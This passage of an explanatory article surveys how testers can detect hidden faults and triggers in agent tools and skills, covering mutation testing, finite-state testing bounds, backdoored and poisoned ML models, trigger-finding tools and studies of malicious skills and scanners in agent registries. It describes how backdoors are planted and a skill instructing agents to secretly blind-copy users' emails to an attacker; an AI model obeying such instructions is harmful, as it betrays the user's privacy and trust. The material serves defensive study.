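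Researchers disagree on how to interpret such comparisons. *Revisiting the relationship between fault detection, test adequacy criteria* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) describes "substantial confusion" about whether and how experiments should control for the number of tests.

The evidence is stronger for using mutants to improve tests than for using the score to predict how many faults the tests will find. Fraser and Just (2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* and found that developers who used mutation testing wrote more tests and left fewer mutants alive. Their study of past high-priority faults suggests that mutation testing would have revealed a gap in the tests when developers introduced those faults. Knowing that no probe uses an amount of zero is more useful to someone probing a converter than knowing that the score is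 75 per cent.

### Language models that plant the faults

Traditional mutation tools make mechanical changes, like replacing a plus with a minus, but a language model can plant the kind of fault a tester is worried about. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes how ACH, the test-writing system from the third section, does this for privacy faults.

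ACH starts with a written description of a concern, here based on past privacy faults. A model adds a similar bug to a piece of code, and the system keeps the altered code, called a mutant, if the existing tests miss it. The model then judges whether the mutant is equivalent to the original. If it doesn't seem equivalent, the model writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant.

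ACH produced 9,095 mutants (versions of code with a planted privacy fault) and 571 new tests from 10,795 pieces of code. A system that kept only tests running new lines of code would have thrown away 277 of those tests, nearly half. Engineers working on Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73 per cent of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36 per cent relevant to privacy, so planting a privacy fault doesn't guarantee a relevant test.

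By itself, the model found only 47 per cent of equivalent mutants, and 21 per cent of the mutants it called equivalent were not. Simple preprocessing, which removed the obvious cases, raised both its recall and its precision to about 95 per cent. Missing an equivalent mutant did little harm because, as Harman and colleagues explain, ACH keeps only tests that kill a mutant, and no test can kill an equivalent one.

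Models can also use surviving mutants as feedback. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) describes MUTGEN, a system that repeatedly shows a model which mutants its tests have missed and asks for better tests. The resulting tests killed about 89 per cent of the mutants in two collections of Java programming exercises, more than tests from a leading conventional generator or from a model without the feedback. These scores don't measure how many real faults the tests would find.

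### Grading probes on a stand-in

A tester can plant faults in a copy of a local tool or a skill's scripts, but not in a remote tool, because its code is on someone else's machine. For a remote tool, the tester can build a stand-in, a program with the same description and input schema but with code the tester controls. The tester plants faults in the stand-in, runs the probes on it, and counts how many faults they catch.

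Published benchmarks, such as PBT-Bench from the fourth section, use the same approach. The altered tools in the ProbeID experiments and the attacks that researchers plant to evaluate scanners serve a similar purpose.

A stand-in is also cheaper to test. Running 300 probes on each of 200 mutants takes 60,000 calls, which could be expensive on a remote service that charges per call. Those calls cost almost nothing on the tester's own computer, and a stand-in for a payment tool doesn't have to move any money.

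The resulting score measures the quality of the probes, not of the stranger's tool. If the stand-in keeps its rates in a table, none of its mutants will resemble the converter in the first section, which switches to old rates after a hundred calls. The tester has to think of that fault and add it deliberately.

Budd and colleagues added new kinds of mutant as they learned about common mistakes. They noticed that FORTRAN programmers often forgot that the language's loops always ran at least once, so they added a mutant that changed this rule. A tester of agent tools could similarly draw on the cases in the second section, by planting an extra email recipient, a description that changes after three calls, or a crash that begins on a certain date.

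The source of the faults can affect the score. Andrews (2005) concluded that automatically generated mutants resembled real faults, but that hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. Probes that do badly on a benchmark of hand-planted faults might therefore do better on ordinary bugs.

The tester must also be careful about which mutants to call equivalent. Suppose a stand-in for an email tool secretly copies each message to a second address but returns the usual reply. If the tester looks only at replies, no probe can kill this mutant. If the tester then removes it from the count as equivalent, the probes' failure to detect the theft will raise the score. A mutant that differs only in its side effects should stay in the count.

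### When the tool's author is hostile

The postmark-mcp developer sabotaged a good email tool with a single line, so the program's text was still very close to that of a correct one. But the competent programmer hypothesis is about the mistakes people make while trying to write a correct program. A hostile author can deliberately choose a fault that ordinary testing is unlikely to find.

The coupling effect doesn't help much here either. Most mutants alter code that normal requests use, so a good set of normal requests can kill them, but hidden misbehaviour can sit in extra code that runs only when its trigger occurs. If the converter's author adds a line that takes 1 per cent off every result from 1 January 2028 onwards, the five probes in the table above would all pass in December 2026, even though their mutation score is 100 per cent. Even among honest faults, Just and colleagues couldn't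 link some kinds to mutants, including extra code and values that only one key reaches.

An author who can predict the probes has another advantage. In the "beat the system" experiment, the errors stayed the same and the tester could choose only the inputs, but a hostile author can look at a published set of probes and write a fault that none of them will expose.

The score can be used to estimate how many real faults remain only if planted and real faults are equally easy to catch. If probes catch 45 of 50 planted faults and also find 9 real ones, the same 90 per cent success rate would imply 10 real faults in total, with one left to find. *Fault-Based Testing* compares this to estimating the number of fish in a lake by tagging some and seeing how many of the tagged fish are caught. The calculation is useless for a tool that passes every probe, because it gives an estimate of zero real faults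 whether the probes caught 45 of the planted faults or only 2.

To work out how likely it is that a tool that passes the probes is bad, the tester needs to know how common bad tools are and how often the probes would catch the faults those tools really contain. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 tools are malicious, and the probes catch 90 of them without rejecting any good tools. Of the 910 tools that pass, 10 are malicious, or about 1 per cent. But if the probes set off none of the malicious tools' triggers, all 1,000 tools pass and 10 per cent of them are malicious, the same share as before the test. The probes could have a mutation score of 90 per cent in both cases.

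## Can enough probing rule out a hidden trigger?

No number of probes can rule out a hidden trigger unless the tester already knows something that limits what the trigger could be. For example, if the tester knows that a tool's replies depend only on the current request and the three before it, a finite set of tests can rule out a trigger in the order of calls. How far probing falls short depends on whether the trigger lies in the input, earlier calls or the tool's surroundings.

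### One value among 2^64

Suppose the converter accepts a reference number with each request, which can be any whole number from 0 to 2^64 − 1. That makes about 18 billion billion possible numbers, and the converter gives a wrong answer for exactly one of them. A tester who tries *n* different numbers at random finds it with probability

*n* / 2^64

For a billion probes, this is about 5 in 100 billion. Those probes would take twelve days at a thousand a second. Trying every number would take 585 years at a billion a second.

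By the calculation in the fifth section, a billion clean probes show that at most about 3 in a billion random requests fail. This bound gives little protection against somebody who knows which number triggers the failure, because that person has no reason to pick requests at random. Agents often copy the details of a request from an email or web page, so a stranger may be able to supply them.

RemoteLock, an Android app, had a trigger of this kind. It lets people lock and unlock their phones by texting a keyword they have chosen. *TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) reported that the app also unlocked the phone for anyone who texted one particular string of more than 50 letters. There are over 10^70 strings of that length, so nobody would have found the right one by sending random messages. The researchers found it by analysing the app's code, then confirmed it on a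 real phone.

A tester can improve the odds by trying likely values, such as zero, the largest permitted number and one million. Accidental bugs often show up at these values, but a deliberate trigger will show up there only if its author chose predictably.

### Triggers that depend on earlier calls

In 1956 Edward Moore described thought experiments on sealed machines, in which an experimenter enters inputs, watches the outputs and tries to work out what is inside. This line of research studies finite-state machines, which are always in one of a fixed number of states. The current state and the next input determine the machine's reply and its next state. One of Moore's examples was a combination lock, whose outputs reveal nothing until someone enters the whole combination.

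In general, no finite set of tests can prove that a sealed machine is correct. If the longest test has *N* inputs, a faulty machine can behave correctly for the first *N* inputs and incorrectly from then on (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024, *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*). The tester therefore has to assume something about the machine, usually a limit on how many states it has.

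Given such a limit, complete testing is possible. In the 1970s M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow independently found a way to do it, now known as the W-method. The tester starts with a specification, which is itself a finite-state machine, and allows the tool up to *k* more states than the specification has. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) gives the set of tests as

*T* = *P* · *I*^(≤ *k*+1) · *W*

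Each test consists of three input sequences. The first comes from *P*, which contains sequences that lead to each state in the specification. The second is a sequence of up to *k* + 1 inputs, and the tests together cover every such sequence in order to reach any extra states. The third comes from *W*, which contains sequences whose replies show which state the machine is in. For a shopping basket that holds at most one item, *P* would contain "do nothing" and "add an item", and *W* would contain "list the contents".

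If a tool passes all these tests and the limit on its states is correct, it will match the specification on every possible sequence of inputs. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) calls this a strong guarantee, since a finite number of tests covers infinitely many sequences.

The converter should behave the same way however often an agent calls it, so its specification has one state. Suppose the tester uses only three different requests, converting 100 dollars into euros, pounds or yen. With a single state, *P* and *W* are unnecessary, and the tests are all sequences of up to *k* + 1 of these requests.

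A faulty converter might answer the first three requests correctly and every later one wrongly. It needs four states to track whether it has already received zero, one, two, or at least three requests, which is three more states than the specification has. If the tester allows for only two extra states, the tests are the 27 sequences of three requests, and the faulty converter passes them all. If the tester allows for three, the tests are the 81 sequences of four requests, and the converter fails each one on the last request.

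Any one of those 81 tests would have exposed this call counter. The tester needs the other 80 because a different tool with four states could work like a combination lock. If it went wrong only on a request for pounds that came right after requests for yen, euros and yen, in that order, just one of the 81 tests would catch it.

| Extra states allowed | Requests in each test | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
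| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 81 |
| 10 | 11 | 177,147 |
| 20 | 21 | About 10.5 billion |
| 100 | 101 | About 1.5 × 10^48 |

The last row would cover the converter from the first section, which switches to last year's rates after a hundred calls in a day. A tester who suspected a call counter could catch that converter with a single run of 101 calls. The number in that row is enormous because the testing must also rule out every other machine with up to 101 states.

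More kinds of request make the numbers worse. With all 870 conversions between thirty currencies, allowing for three extra states takes about 573 billion tests. For specifications with more than one state, *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) gives a worst case proportional to

*i*^(*k*+1) × *n*³

where *i* is the number of possible inputs and *n* the number of states in the specification. Doubling the size of the specification multiplies the work by eight, while allowing one more extra state multiplies it by *i*.

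*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) uses the number of extra states to measure a tester's uncertainty about the black box. Vaandrager and Melse object that a black-box tester usually has no good reason to assume this number is small, because each yes-or-no value a program stores can double its number of states. A tool that stores one 64-bit number can have 2^64 states.

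Vaandrager and Melse propose limiting how far away the extra states are instead of how many there are. They prove that some existing methods, including the W-method, also catch every faulty machine whose states can all be reached by a sequence in *P* followed by at most *k* inputs, which solves a problem Frederick Hennie posed in 1964. In the converter example, the same 81 tests then cover tools with up to 40 states, if each state can be reached in three requests or fewer. This result helps with tools that have many states near the start, but the converter's switch to old rates is a hundred calls away, so the tester would still need *k* = 100.

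The guarantee also requires every test to begin in the tool's starting state. A tester can restart a local tool, but only the operator of a remote tool knows whether it has kept any state from earlier calls.

### Conditions that the tester doesn't control

A tester can choose the arguments of a call and build up a history of earlier calls. The tester controls only some of the other conditions, such as the date, the machine and the network. Extra probes can't reveal a trigger whose condition never arises during the trial, as with the trigger dates in the fifth section.

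For a local tool, the tester can at least change the clock, but has to pick the right time. *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware* (Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, 2007) analysed a version of NetSky, an email worm, that attacked only on 26 February 2004 between six and nine in the morning. Setting the clock to noon on every day of 2004 would have missed the attack, and picking hours at random from that year would have triggered it about once in 2,900 tries.

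A trigger can also depend on location. One harmless app that Fratantonio and colleagues examined displays a welcome message when its user is at Yamagata Station in Japan. A tester anywhere else would have to fake the phone's location to see the message, and would need to know which location to fake. The researchers note that a malicious app could use the same kind of check to act only in a war zone.

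Some programs also look for signs that they are running in a test environment. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) compares detectors on malicious packages from npm. On average, the detectors caught 39.5 per cent of the packages that checked their environment, the lowest rate for any evasion technique in the study.

The operator of a remote tool controls all of these conditions and could also start the misbehavior manually. The trigger would then be a person's future decision, and the program may contain no sign of it during the trial.

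### When the tool is itself an AI model

Some tools are AI models, and a hidden trigger in an AI model is called a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model to decide whether to approve loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company could plant a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by slightly changing it, for example in the last few digits of the requested amount, and then sell this service to applicants.

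The paper proves that a dishonest company can plant a backdoor in any model so that black-box testing won't reveal it. The proof uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The company adds a signature check to the model and triggers the backdoor by hiding a valid signature in small details of the application. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger it. Even a tester who can query both the clean model and the altered one can't feasibly find an input on which they differ.

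The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the tester has realistic computing power. A tester with unlimited time could try every input.

A long password in an ordinary program would also defeat random probing, as RemoteLock's did. But anyone who reads the code or sees the password entered can use it too. With signatures, a person who reads the code would find the check but couldn't pass it, and seeing some signed inputs wouldn't help anyone produce new ones.

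Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result, in which even someone with the whole model and its training data can't tell that it has a backdoor. The dishonest company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. The proof covers two simple kinds of model:

- For random Fourier features, a method that passes data through randomly chosen waves, it assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. This follows if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case.
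- For random networks with one hidden layer, it assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. Its hardness rests in turn on the planted clique problem, which is to find a fully connected group hidden in a large random network.

Nobody has proved these assumptions, but cryptographers widely use similar ones. The stronger result doesn't cover the large language models behind many current AI tools.

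There is also a limit on what attackers can hide in a model by poisoning, or tampering with, its training examples. The attacker shows the model many inputs labelled by whether they contain the trigger, and the model learns to recognise it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, observes that a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise the trigger too. So an attacker can't use poisoning to teach the model a trigger that is too hard for any defender to learn from examples.

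Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rose together when the trigger depended on a single secret position in the text, but both stayed at chance when it depended on a cryptographically hard problem.

Kaneko's proof doesn't help someone probing a remote AI tool, because it assumes the defender has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and many inputs that set off the backdoor. It also doesn't contradict the earlier results, since the attackers in those tamper with the random numbers used in training or build the check into the model directly.

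### How elaborate real triggers are

These proofs describe the best an attacker could do, and most known attackers do much less. Of the 6,420 malicious packages in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, 80.3 per cent used no evasion technique. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) finds that most malicious packages, 15,583 of them, act as soon as somebody installs or downloads them. Installing one of those in a monitored sandbox would usually trigger it. Where packages did try to hide, about 85 per cent of the techniques recorded were Base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse.

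These figures probably make attackers look cruder than they are, because researchers can only count packages that someone has caught. They also describe ordinary software packages, whose authors often want to steal something at once. Still, the triggers in Deadbugz (a count of three calls) and the NuGet libraries (a fixed date) were simple too, and nobody had to break any cryptography to find them.

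### Searching the code for conditions

A tester who has the program can look for its triggers instead of guessing them. Brumley and colleagues built a system called MineSweeper to do this. One of their example programs attacks a website only at 10:06 on 9 November. A tester who tried random minutes of the year would trigger the attack about once in half a million attempts.

MineSweeper runs the program but treats the time as an unknown. When the program checks whether the day is the 9th, MineSweeper notes what would have to be true for the program to go each way, then follows both paths. After four such checks it has a formula for the path that leads to the attack:

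day = 9, hour = 10, month = 11, minute = 6

A separate program called a solver finds values that satisfy the formula. MineSweeper then reruns the program being tested with those values so that an analyst can watch the attack in a controlled environment. MineSweeper doesn't need the tested program's source code.

Brumley and colleagues tested MineSweeper on four real programs. It found all the known triggers in each, taking 9 minutes for NetSky, 28 for MyDoom (another email worm), 21 for a tool that attacks websites on command, and 2 for a program that records keystrokes only in chosen windows. The programs made between 2 and 14 checks that depended on their triggers, so there were few paths to explore. But the researchers already knew that all four had triggers, while someone testing an unfamiliar tool wouldn't know whether it had one.

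No system can tell for every program whether it has a hidden trigger, because that is as hard as telling whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running, which Turing proved impossible. A more practical difficulty is that a program can scramble an input with a cryptographic function and compare the result with a stored value. The solver may then be unable to work backwards to a matching input. But the analyst can still see the check and make the program skip it to find out what the program does when the check passes.

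TriggerScope, the system that found RemoteLock's secret string, searches Android apps without running them. Fratantonio and colleagues designed it for cases where the triggered action looks normal. They imagine a navigation app that gives soldiers the shortest route until a certain date and a longer one afterwards. The app requests no unusual permissions and sends no unexpected data, so a search for suspicious actions would find nothing. TriggerScope instead looks for suspicious conditions, such as one that compares the date, the phone's location or a text message with a fixed value. It then checks whether the condition controls a sensitive operation.

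The researchers applied TriggerScope to 14 malicious apps, 11 of which an outside team had written to be as stealthy as possible. It found a trigger in all 14, while two detectors that looked at permissions or system functions missed 8 and 11. TriggerScope also flagged 35 of 9,313 apps from Google's app store, a false-alarm rate of 0.38 per cent. Two of the 35 had backdoors. One was RemoteLock, and the other would send the phone's location to anybody who texted it the right words.

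Later results were less encouraging. TriggerScope's code isn't public, so Samhi and Bartel wrote their own version from the published description for *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps* (2021). It flagged 99,651 of 508,122 apps, with a false-alarm rate they estimated at more than 17 per cent. They could cut that rate to about 0.3 per cent only by taking drastic steps, such as ignoring 90 per cent of the operations the search counted as sensitive, which could make it miss many real triggers.

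*Difuzer* (2021) presents a system that looks for unusual conditions of any kind, whereas TriggerScope covers only time, location and text messages. Researchers checked 102 apps that the system had flagged and confirmed hidden triggers in 30, so about 71 per cent of the alarms were false. On the same apps, TriggerScope raised 37 alarms, of which 35 were false. Similarly, in the original TriggerScope study, 33 of the 35 flagged store apps had no backdoor. As with the model that judged replies in the third section, most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low.

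Language models can now read code for this purpose too. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) tested 13 of them on 370 malicious and 3,700 harmless packages. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of malicious packages caught with the share of alarms that were right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. The models caught most of the malicious packages but often flagged safe ones too. They were worse at identifying the specific signs of malice in the code, scoring 0.48, and had more trouble with longer packages.

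These methods work on a remote tool only if the tester can get its code. Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledge that a local program can also let a remote server determine when it misbehaves. The program would still need code that responds to the server's signal, and they suggest searching for that code.

### Judging each request as it arrives

A defender who can recognise the triggering request when it comes may not need to find the trigger in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker starts with a normal function and receives a randomly chosen input as the trigger, then changes the function's answer on that input while keeping its answers on almost all other inputs the same. The defender gets either the normal function with an ordinary input or the altered function with its trigger, and must decide which.

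If both players have unlimited computing power, defence in this game is exactly as hard as learning the function from examples. For example, after a few ordinary conversions, a user can work out that the converter multiplies dollars by 0.92. Suppose the trigger is a request to convert exactly 4,317.29 dollars, for which the tool returns 1,252.01 euros. The user can predict that the answer should be 3,971.91 and reject the reply without having guessed that this amount was the trigger. A tool that estimates house prices is harder to defend against because its normal answers are much harder to predict.

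A defender with realistic computing power may be able to recognise a trigger without being able to learn the whole function, because defence can be easier than learning. But with the same computing power, defence is impossible for kinds of function that are rich enough to allow obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that nobody can feasibly work out how it does its job. These include general-purpose programs if secure obfuscation is possible.

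The game is easier for the defender than real life in one respect, because the trigger is random. A real attacker could choose an input for which even the unaltered function's answer would surprise people, such as an unusual house. The game also requires the altered function to behave normally on almost every other input. A time bomb that corrupts every reply from a certain date breaks that rule, and a user who learned the converter's rate from those replies would learn the corrupted rate. The user could avoid this by comparing the replies with an outside source or by using one of Blum's program checkers, where one exists.

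As a related defence for AI models, Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to each input before the model processes it. If a backdoor depends on tiny details of a loan application, the noise may destroy them. But the defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows what noise to expect can design the backdoor to survive it. Enough noise to remove every possible backdoor might also make the model useless on honest applications.

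A user of the converter could do something similar by also asking for 4,310 and 4,325 dollars and checking that the three answers are consistent. This takes three calls instead of one, and it works only because nearby amounts should give nearby results. It would not work for a tool that looks up bank accounts, where changing one digit of the account number should return a different customer.

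## What do scanners and sandbox runs find in tool marketplaces?

A marketplace that has a tool's files can scan them for suspicious code or instructions, or run them in a sandbox, before anyone installs the tool.

Neither scanning nor sandboxing is a purely black-box method. A sandbox run shows the tester the tool's replies and also records side effects such as network connections. Any theft that goes undetected in a sandbox run would therefore also be missed by a tester who made the same calls and saw only the replies. This doesn't hold for wrong answers, because the sandbox runs described below looked mainly for theft and similar abuse, and a currency converter that returned 29 euros for 100 dollars would probably have passed them all.

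### From 98,380 skills to 157

For *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January of that year. They first scanned the skills for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords or downloads and runs a program. A language model helped read the skills' instructions, because malicious wording varies too much for fixed patterns to catch. The scan flagged 4,287 skills, and the researchers set aside the other 94,093 as probably harmless.

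Each of the 4,287 skills then ran in its own sandbox, with fake passwords and keys planted as bait. Each skill received three to five calls with different inputs, some written by a language model to imitate typical, unusual and hostile use. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds. The sandbox recorded suspicious behavior in 762 cases, such as a skill sending the bait to an outside address.

Two researchers reviewed all 762 skills, comparing what each had done with what its documentation promised. They counted a skill as malicious only if both rated it at least probably malicious, and 157 met that standard. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools whose normal work looks suspicious, such as password managers and programs that test network security.

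The 157 are about 1 in 630 of the skills collected. A single publisher who imitated well-known brands supplied 85 of them, so there were fewer than 157 separate attackers. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

One confirmed malicious skill told agents to blind-copy every email to an attacker and not to mention it to the user. The theft was the same as postmark-mcp's, but the instruction was in plain English in the skill's main file. Liu and colleagues found about 84 per cent of the malicious elements they catalogued in such files rather than in scripts, so checking only the code would have missed most of them.

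### Why 99.6 per cent precision is not a detection rate

Liu and colleagues report that their method has a precision of 99.6 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged skills that really are malicious:

precision = malicious skills flagged ÷ all skills flagged

detection rate = malicious skills flagged ÷ all malicious skills present

A scanner that flags ten skills in a marketplace, all of them malicious, has a precision of 100 per cent. If the marketplace contains another 990 malicious skills, the scanner's detection rate is 1 per cent.

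The 99.6 per cent figure comes from a test on 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills. All the malicious skills came from the 157 that the method had already confirmed, so the test couldn't include any that the method misses. The harmless skills came from those that the first scan had not flagged, which left out the password managers and other hard cases.

To look for attacks the method had missed, two of the researchers read 413 of the 4,130 skills that the scan had flagged but the later steps had not confirmed. They classed 8 as missed attacks, 20 as legitimate security tools, and the other 385 (93.2 per cent) as dormant malware whose trigger hadn't gone off during the run.

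If that is right, the 4,130 include about 3,850 dormant threats and 78 missed attacks, and the method caught about 4 per cent of the malicious skills that its first scan flagged. If none of the dormant threats are malicious, it caught about 67 per cent. Neither percentage accounts for any malicious skills among the 94,093 that the researchers set aside at the start.

The 93.2 per cent figure is hard to accept as it stands. Elsewhere in the same paper, the researchers say they don't know how many of the unconfirmed skills are dormant threats. They also say that most of the 605 skills rejected at the last step were harmless tools. That would be more than 300, but the sample implies only about 200 legitimate tools among all 4,130.

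Even the 157 are open to dispute. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) reviewed them again in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* and classed 95 as malicious, 34 as harmless, and 28 as either risky but not malicious or too unclear to call. The two teams disagreed although both could read every file and both set out to separate deliberate abuse from honest mistakes, so the oracle problem remains when a tester can see inside the tool.

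### What a longer run would catch

Sixty seconds is shorter than some known delays. The silent failures in Sharp7Extend, the sabotaged library for industrial machinery, begin 30 to 90 minutes after launch. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they may miss delayed attacks with this limit, and expect longer monitoring under more varied conditions to find more.

Longer sandbox runs take much more machine time. Running 4,287 skills for a minute each takes about three days if they run one after another. At 90 minutes each, it takes 268 days, or a little over four days with 64 running at once. Running all 98,380 skills for 90 minutes each would take about three months, even with 64 running at once.

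The number of calls and the loss of storage also limit what a run can find. By the formula in the fifth section, five clean calls can't rule out a skill that misbehaves on 45 per cent of calls, however long the calls take. Liu and colleagues discarded each sandbox's storage after the run. The missed attacks in their sample store something in one session and use it in a later one, so detecting them would have required a second session with the same storage rather than a longer first one.

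Liu and colleagues found that about 18 per cent of the undocumented behaviours in the confirmed skills occurred only under certain conditions, which a short sandbox run may never meet.

### Reading and running the same skills

Liu and colleagues ran only skills that had already looked suspicious, so their results don't show what a sandbox would find in the rest. Pandey and colleagues, whose hand check of 140 skills appeared in the fifth section, ran all but three of the 6,309 skills they collected, regardless of whether the files looked suspicious.

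Half of the skills contained evidence that they could run shell commands, which give a program broad control of the user's machine. The sandbox recorded about 1 in 12 skills actually running one. A skill may need a particular request before it runs a command, and one session includes few requests.

The scan and the sandbox run mostly flagged different skills. The researchers recorded signs of malicious intent separately from risk, which covers skills that could cause unintended harm, for example by giving an agent more authority than its task requires.

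| Flagged by | Signs of malicious intent | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scan and sandbox run | 11 | 978 |
| Scan only | 292 | 1,653 |
| Sandbox run only | 33 | 708 |

Of the 303 skills the scan flagged for malicious intent, the sandbox run flagged only 11. The other 292 aren't all sandbox failures. About a third of the skills with any sign of malicious intent were hacking tools that their authors had openly published, and such a tool may do nothing to the person who installs it. Some of the scan's verdicts may also be wrong. The sandbox's 33 additional findings are doubtful too, because it reported only three kinds of threat, and two of those were already known to produce false alarms.

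The scan and the sandbox run disagree partly because they can observe different things. The scan flagged 703 skills for relying on unvetted outside software, while the sandbox run flagged one. A skill's files name the software it will download, but a short session may never need that software. The sandbox run flagged more skills for letting a compromise spread from one component to others (730 against 526), since that can depend on how the components interact.

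One group of skills came with a setup script that permanently changes the agent's configuration. No other file in these skills mentions the script, so the agent in the sandbox never ran it, and more trial calls probably would not have changed that.

A sandbox can also record actions that a skill didn't cause, because the agent running the skill executes commands of its own. Pandey and colleagues ran most skills once, with no comparison run. For a smaller group, they also ran the agent without the skill. The agent used the shell and read the machine's settings in every one of those runs, so those actions revealed nothing about the skills.

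The researchers also could not rely on the declarations that come with skills. An author can list the tools that a skill may use without asking the user, but only 770 of 6,061 skills had such a list, and 59 per cent of those lists understated what the skill could do.

Metano Labs, which employs three of the five authors, built and runs the scanner that produced these figures. No outsider has evaluated the scanner. When the researchers rescanned 89 skills, 84 per cent received the same verdict.

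*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, found the sandbox much more useful. It tested a language model on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Judging from the skills' contents alone, the model had an F1 score of 0.70. Sandbox evidence raised this to 0.85, and adding a scan's findings raised it to 0.89. With both, the system caught 68 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of the harmless ones.

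Part of that gain may have come from the agent reading the skills' instructions rather than running them. The agent in this sandbox skips any step that looks harmful and records what it skipped and why. Its record can therefore show that a skill asks for the user's passwords, even if the skill never gets them. Over half the test skills were also malicious, whereas Pandey and colleagues took skills as they found them in the marketplaces. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that a skill can't be assumed harmless just because nothing bad happens in a sandbox run.

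### Three scanners on one registry

ClawHub, the public skill registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, shows the results of several scanners for each skill. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three of them in June 2026. One uses a language model, one matches fixed patterns in the files, and the third is VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs.

All three scanners assessed 61,990 skills, and their verdicts differed on 23,702. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446. A registry that blocked every flagged skill would lose 39 per cent of the skills assessed, while one that blocked only those flagged by all three would lose fewer than 1 per cent.

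A flag usually meant "suspicious" rather than "malicious". The language-model scanner gave the stronger label to just one skill.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the scanners disagree because they look for different things. The study used a snapshot of the registry from three weeks earlier and an overlapping set of scanners. VirusTotal looks for known malware in a skill's files. SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner, looks at what the instructions tell an agent to do and how much authority they require. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub itself had judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 14. SkillSpector flagged 75 per cent of the 25,504 skills judged suspicious, while VirusTotal flagged 13 per cent.

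The scanners were therefore partly measuring different things. One skill copies meeting notes to the user's computer using the user's own login. ClawHub rated it clean because it does this openly. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, which is also reasonable because the skill has access to private meetings.

But ClawHub's verdicts came from a language model rather than people. For 50 of the 206 malicious skills, none of the three scanners had flagged anything, and the model relied on other information, such as where the skill came from. Koc and colleagues conclude that registries should combine several kinds of scanner. They work for NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation, so they have an interest in that conclusion, though the small overlap between the scanners supports it.

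Xiong and Zhang compared their three scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. Of the skills the reviewers thought deserved a closer look, the language-model scanner had flagged 61 per cent, VirusTotal 25 per cent and the pattern matcher 22 per cent. The reviewers also wanted a closer look at about a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These estimates apply only to the 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to the scanned versions, and a skill that deserves a closer look isn't necessarily malicious.

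### How often detectors are wrong

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published a broader comparison, running six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven collections. Public registries use four of the detectors, and the other two, skillscan-security and skill-vetter, come from the wider community. The table gives results for detectors that use only fixed rules and for those that use a language model (Qwen3.6).

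| Detector | Method | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | Rules | 92.6% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Rules | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| SkillSpector | Rules and language model | 31.3% | 7.0% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 12.5% | 13.6% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules and language model | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter | Language model | 7.0% | 6.3% |

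Skill-vetter had the best overall result. Liu and colleagues found 157 malicious skills among 98,380. On a registry with that mix, skill-vetter would catch 146 of the malicious skills and flag about 6,200 harmless ones if its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. Somebody would then have to sort through more than forty false alarms for each malicious skill caught.

The detector's miss rate rose sharply on unfamiliar material. When Yang and colleagues tried it on another collection, it missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills, or 71 per cent. They then rewrote its instructions to correct the earlier errors. With GPT-5.4, this cut the misses on the new collection from about 52 to 32, but with Qwen3.6 the misses rose slightly.

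The detectors that use language models often detected the malicious part of a skill but passed the skill anyway, which accounted for 64 to 90 per cent of their misses, depending on the detector. In more than half of its misses, skill-vetter detected a malicious instruction but passed the skill because it contained no program to carry the instruction out. An agent can carry out the instruction itself, so the lack of a program doesn't make a skill safe, though that reasoning might suit ordinary software.

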